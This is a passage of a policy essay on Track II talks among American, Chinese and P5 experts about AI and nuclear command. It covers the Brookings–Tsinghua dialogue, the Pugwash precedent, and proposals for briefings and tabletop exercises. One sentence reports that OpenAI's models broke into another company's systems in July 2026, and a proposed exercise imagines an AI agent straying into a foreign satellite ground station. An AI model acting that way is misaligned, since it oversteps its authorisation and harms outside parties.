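Another, simpler explanation for the American half of the sentence is that the United States had made its own promise in 2022 and did not need Brookings to suggest the principle.

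The dialogue may have mattered more on the Chinese side. Chinese experts who work closely with the state would be unlikely to let an American think tank publish a position on nuclear weapons in their name if senior officials objected. So by the spring of 2024, the Biden administration had some reason to think that Beijing could accept such a sentence. This is an inference, and the Americans could have learned the same thing from the official talks in Geneva that May. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi summit in Beijing should make shared AI risks a priority* also credits the unofficial dialogue with helping to prepare the Geneva talks. The claim is plausible and comes from outside the dialogue, but it is only an assertion.

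The link to the incident channel of September 2026 is weaker. In an essay from before Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Xiao Qian called for stronger communication about major AI incidents. On 3 September, Xiao (2026) added details in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, suggesting that agencies first name emergency contact points and then build a fuller crisis mechanism. Three weeks later, the two governments agreed to set up a channel.

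The timing is weak evidence of the dialogue's influence, because other people had the same idea. Elmgren and Koh had proposed an AI incident channel after the May summit, independently of the dialogue. In July, OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems, which gave every government a reason to think about warnings. The formal proposal came from the US Treasury, and Xiao complained in an article that Beijing had not set out a clear agenda and was leaving much of it to the Americans. The dialogue probably helped make the idea familiar in Beijing, but no public evidence shows that it did more.

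### The Young Professionals Network

The P5 governments launched an unofficial group of their own, the Young Professionals Network, as a pilot project at their Paris conference in December 2021. According to CSIS's *P5 Young Professionals Network*, it has 15 members, three from each country, who work in universities or think tanks. The governments agreed on an age limit of 40. The members are supposed to make the P5 process more open, think of new ways to reduce strategic risks, and become a lasting community of specialists.

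The network's independence depends on which state chairs the P5. According to the Primakov Center, the network met under the auspices of the Russian foreign ministry between January and July 2024, when Russia was chair. The Primakov Center coordinated the meetings with another Russian organisation, the Center for Energy and Security Studies, which also started an expert track for researchers and former officials. The network and the expert track both met in person in Bishkek and in Glion, Switzerland. They discussed the NPT, the International Atomic Energy Agency and joint measures to reduce risk, but the Primakov Center's account does not mention AI.

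The experts at the Normandy roundtable that December wanted the new expert track to take up AI in nuclear command. That makes sense because the track already has a link to the official talks and includes people who know how ministries work. The younger network could help later, because some of its members will be running arms control departments in fifteen years and will know whom to call in the other four capitals. That is a slow way to reduce the risk of war, and nobody can yet measure its effect. Shah's commentary for the European Leadership Network urged the five states not to let the network lapse when the NPT review cycle ended in May 2026. It is unclear whether they have renewed the network.

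### The Pugwash precedent

People who defend unofficial talks usually point to Pugwash. Scientists from both sides of the cold war first met in 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash and kept meeting for decades. Their organisation shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, one of its founders.

Pugwash's present leaders, Hallberg, Al-Shahristani and colleagues (2026), write in *The NPT at a Crossroads* that its quiet diplomacy played an important role in creating the security environment that led to the NPT. They give no evidence, and it is hard to imagine what would count as evidence, because many things shaped the security environment of the 1960s, including the Cuban missile crisis and China's first nuclear test.

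Historians can trace a smaller idea much more closely. In September 1962, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference in London proposed sealed, automatic seismic stations that would detect underground nuclear tests without foreign staff on Soviet soil. That December, Nikita Khrushchev offered John F. Kennedy three of them, so the idea had moved from unofficial talks into a superpower's negotiating position within three months. But the two governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow in addition to the stations. Their 1963 treaty did not cover underground tests, so the stations were not needed.

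The limits on missile defences in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty are a more ambiguous case. American scientists had spent years telling Soviet colleagues, at Pugwash and elsewhere, that missile defences would speed up the arms race. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, who studied Soviet sources and interviewed participants for *Unarmed Forces* (1999), argues that these contacts helped change minds in Moscow. But the US government was making the same argument directly, and the defences were expensive and unreliable, so it is hard to say how much the scientists added.

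Evangelista also found that outside ideas had difficulty entering the Soviet system but could quickly become policy once a scientist had the leader's attention. Scientists in Washington gained access more easily but had more trouble turning it into policy. If Beijing today works as the Soviet system did, a few well-connected experts at Tsinghua may matter more than a much larger number of American experts.

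The Pugwash precedent makes today's talks look more promising than they are in one respect, because the Pugwash scientists knew at least as much about seismology as the officials they advised. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in AI, where companies and universities hold much of the knowledge while governments hold the authority. A retired general and a professor of international relations can discuss escalation without knowing why an AI model failed to follow its instructions. The Normandy experts recognised this problem in 2023, when they asked for talks that would include computer scientists and large technology companies.

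### What weakens unofficial talks

Chinese and Russian participants are close to the state. The published Chinese team in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue includes two retired senior colonels who had worked at the National Defense University, and Tsinghua CISS says that some important members prefer not to be named. American participants also have government connections. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes both sides of another dialogue as having such connections. Participants differ more in what they can say afterwards. An American former official can attack the president's policy in a newspaper, but a Chinese or Russian researcher who attacked their own government's policy that way would be taking a serious risk.

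At the Brookings webinar, a journalist asked how the American and Chinese approaches to military AI differed. After a pause, Schneider said that Washington had published its policies and that the participants were still waiting for something comparable from China. After more than five years of private talks, the American team could not publicly describe Chinese policy. Xiao's criticism of Beijing's missing agenda shows that Chinese experts have some room to criticize the government, but it concerned China's preparation for talks, not its armed forces.

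Chinese experts' closeness to the state is useful because they can report back to officials, though an expert with no official contacts could speak more freely.

The political climate also affects who is willing to attend. Xiao writes that researchers worry about visas and trouble for their employers if they take part. The talks with China have continued despite this. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes this to mutual interest rather than trust, since both governments see that AI could cause an escalation neither wants.

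The organisations that convene unofficial talks also evaluate them. *The P5 Process* (2020), by King's College London and the European Leadership Network, calls its own project "particularly successful" in encouraging transparency. It may well have been, but organisations that need further grants have a reason to judge their own work favourably.

Duplication among unofficial talks is easy to find. In 2023, P5 experts met twice in Geneva for the Normandy initiative, and the 14 experts whose views Baklitskiy and Opatowski report met in nearby Montreux. Americans and Chinese have several parallel dialogues, including an annual one on the whole relationship, described in *The U.S.-China Relationship Heads Toward Stabilization* (Thornton and Sparkman, 2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* lists a need for shared definitions and tailored war games,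 both of which the Brookings–Tsinghua teams have worked on for years. Some overlap is healthy, because one dialogue can continue when another loses its funding or its Russian participants. But a group that starts again from definitions loses a year it could have spent on harder problems.

Shah warns the five governments not to assume that all these findings reach the officials who need them. Some evidence supports this. In December 2023 the Normandy experts asked for a special session on AI and nuclear weapons at the next NPT Review Conference. Two years later, experts at another meeting noted that no NPT meeting had discussed the subject substantively, according to GCSP's *U.S.-China Expert Meeting on AI and Nuclear Energy* (2025). But officials may have read the recommendation and disliked it, in which case better communication would not help.

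### Briefings and commissioned exercises

Shah proposes that the convenors of the main dialogues present their findings directly to the P5. They could do so in periodic briefings, in a special session of the official talks or through a single reporting channel. This would require almost no resources, and it would at least show officials where five different groups had reached the same conclusion.

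Having convenors brief the P5 could also go wrong. The P5 work by consensus, so one government could keep out a convenor it disliked, and the others might hear only from the most cautious groups. Convenors would be tempted to present their own proposals as the experts' view. Each briefing should therefore include the experts' main disagreements, even without naming who held each view. A summary of the December 2024 roundtable would have been more useful to a P5 official if it had given the number of experts who opposed neural networks in warning systems and the others' reasons for not opposing them.

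Shah's other idea, that the five commission table-top exercises from outside experts, is better suited to an incident clause. In these exercises, participants talk through an imaginary crisis. Officials are more likely to read the findings of an exercise they commissioned.

The P5 could commission an exercise about an AI agent that strays into a foreign satellite ground station. Five mixed teams could play the same crisis using different versions of a clause on how governments must reply to questions about an incident. The deadline for a reply might be 15 minutes in one version and an hour in another. One version might let a government answer "under investigation", while another required an explanation. The convenors would record when each team became suspicious, what it asked, and whether the answer calmed it. Retired officers and AI engineers could find many of the bad clauses this way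 before diplomats had to defend them.

The results of an exercise would need to be interpreted with caution. Players know that nobody will die, and retired officers may not know how their old command works now. An exercise is useful for finding clauses that confuse people, but it provides much less evidence of whether a real government would obey them.

### What to leave to governments

Unofficial experts are particularly well suited to working on definitions. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams took almost five years to publish their first glossaries, while the P5, by Xiao's count, spent ten on their nuclear glossary. The experts could go faster partly because they didn't have to agree on definitions. For an incident clause, they would also have to list the cases that would be classified the same way under both sides' definitions. A first agreement could cover those cases, and officials could negotiate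 the rest.

Experts can also draft wording that no government is ready to propose. A diplomat who proposes a duty to report stray cyber tools seems to admit that the country has some, but a professor can propose it, see how the Russian and Chinese participants react, and withdraw it without embarrassing anyone. In the June 2026 collection with Xiao, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua similarly suggests that Track II experts could begin working out which strategic systems besides nuclear weapons should stay under human control. Sun also calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic, which is useful for a Western drafter to know early.

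Unofficial experts cannot make promises on behalf of an armed force, describe its secret systems, approve a duty officer's standard reply, or check whether a rival has stayed out of a warning network. Officials have to do all of that in peacetime. In a crisis, a retired American officer might still reach an old acquaintance in Beijing by telephone. The acquaintance could pass on a message, but probably wouldn't know what operations China's cyber forces were running.
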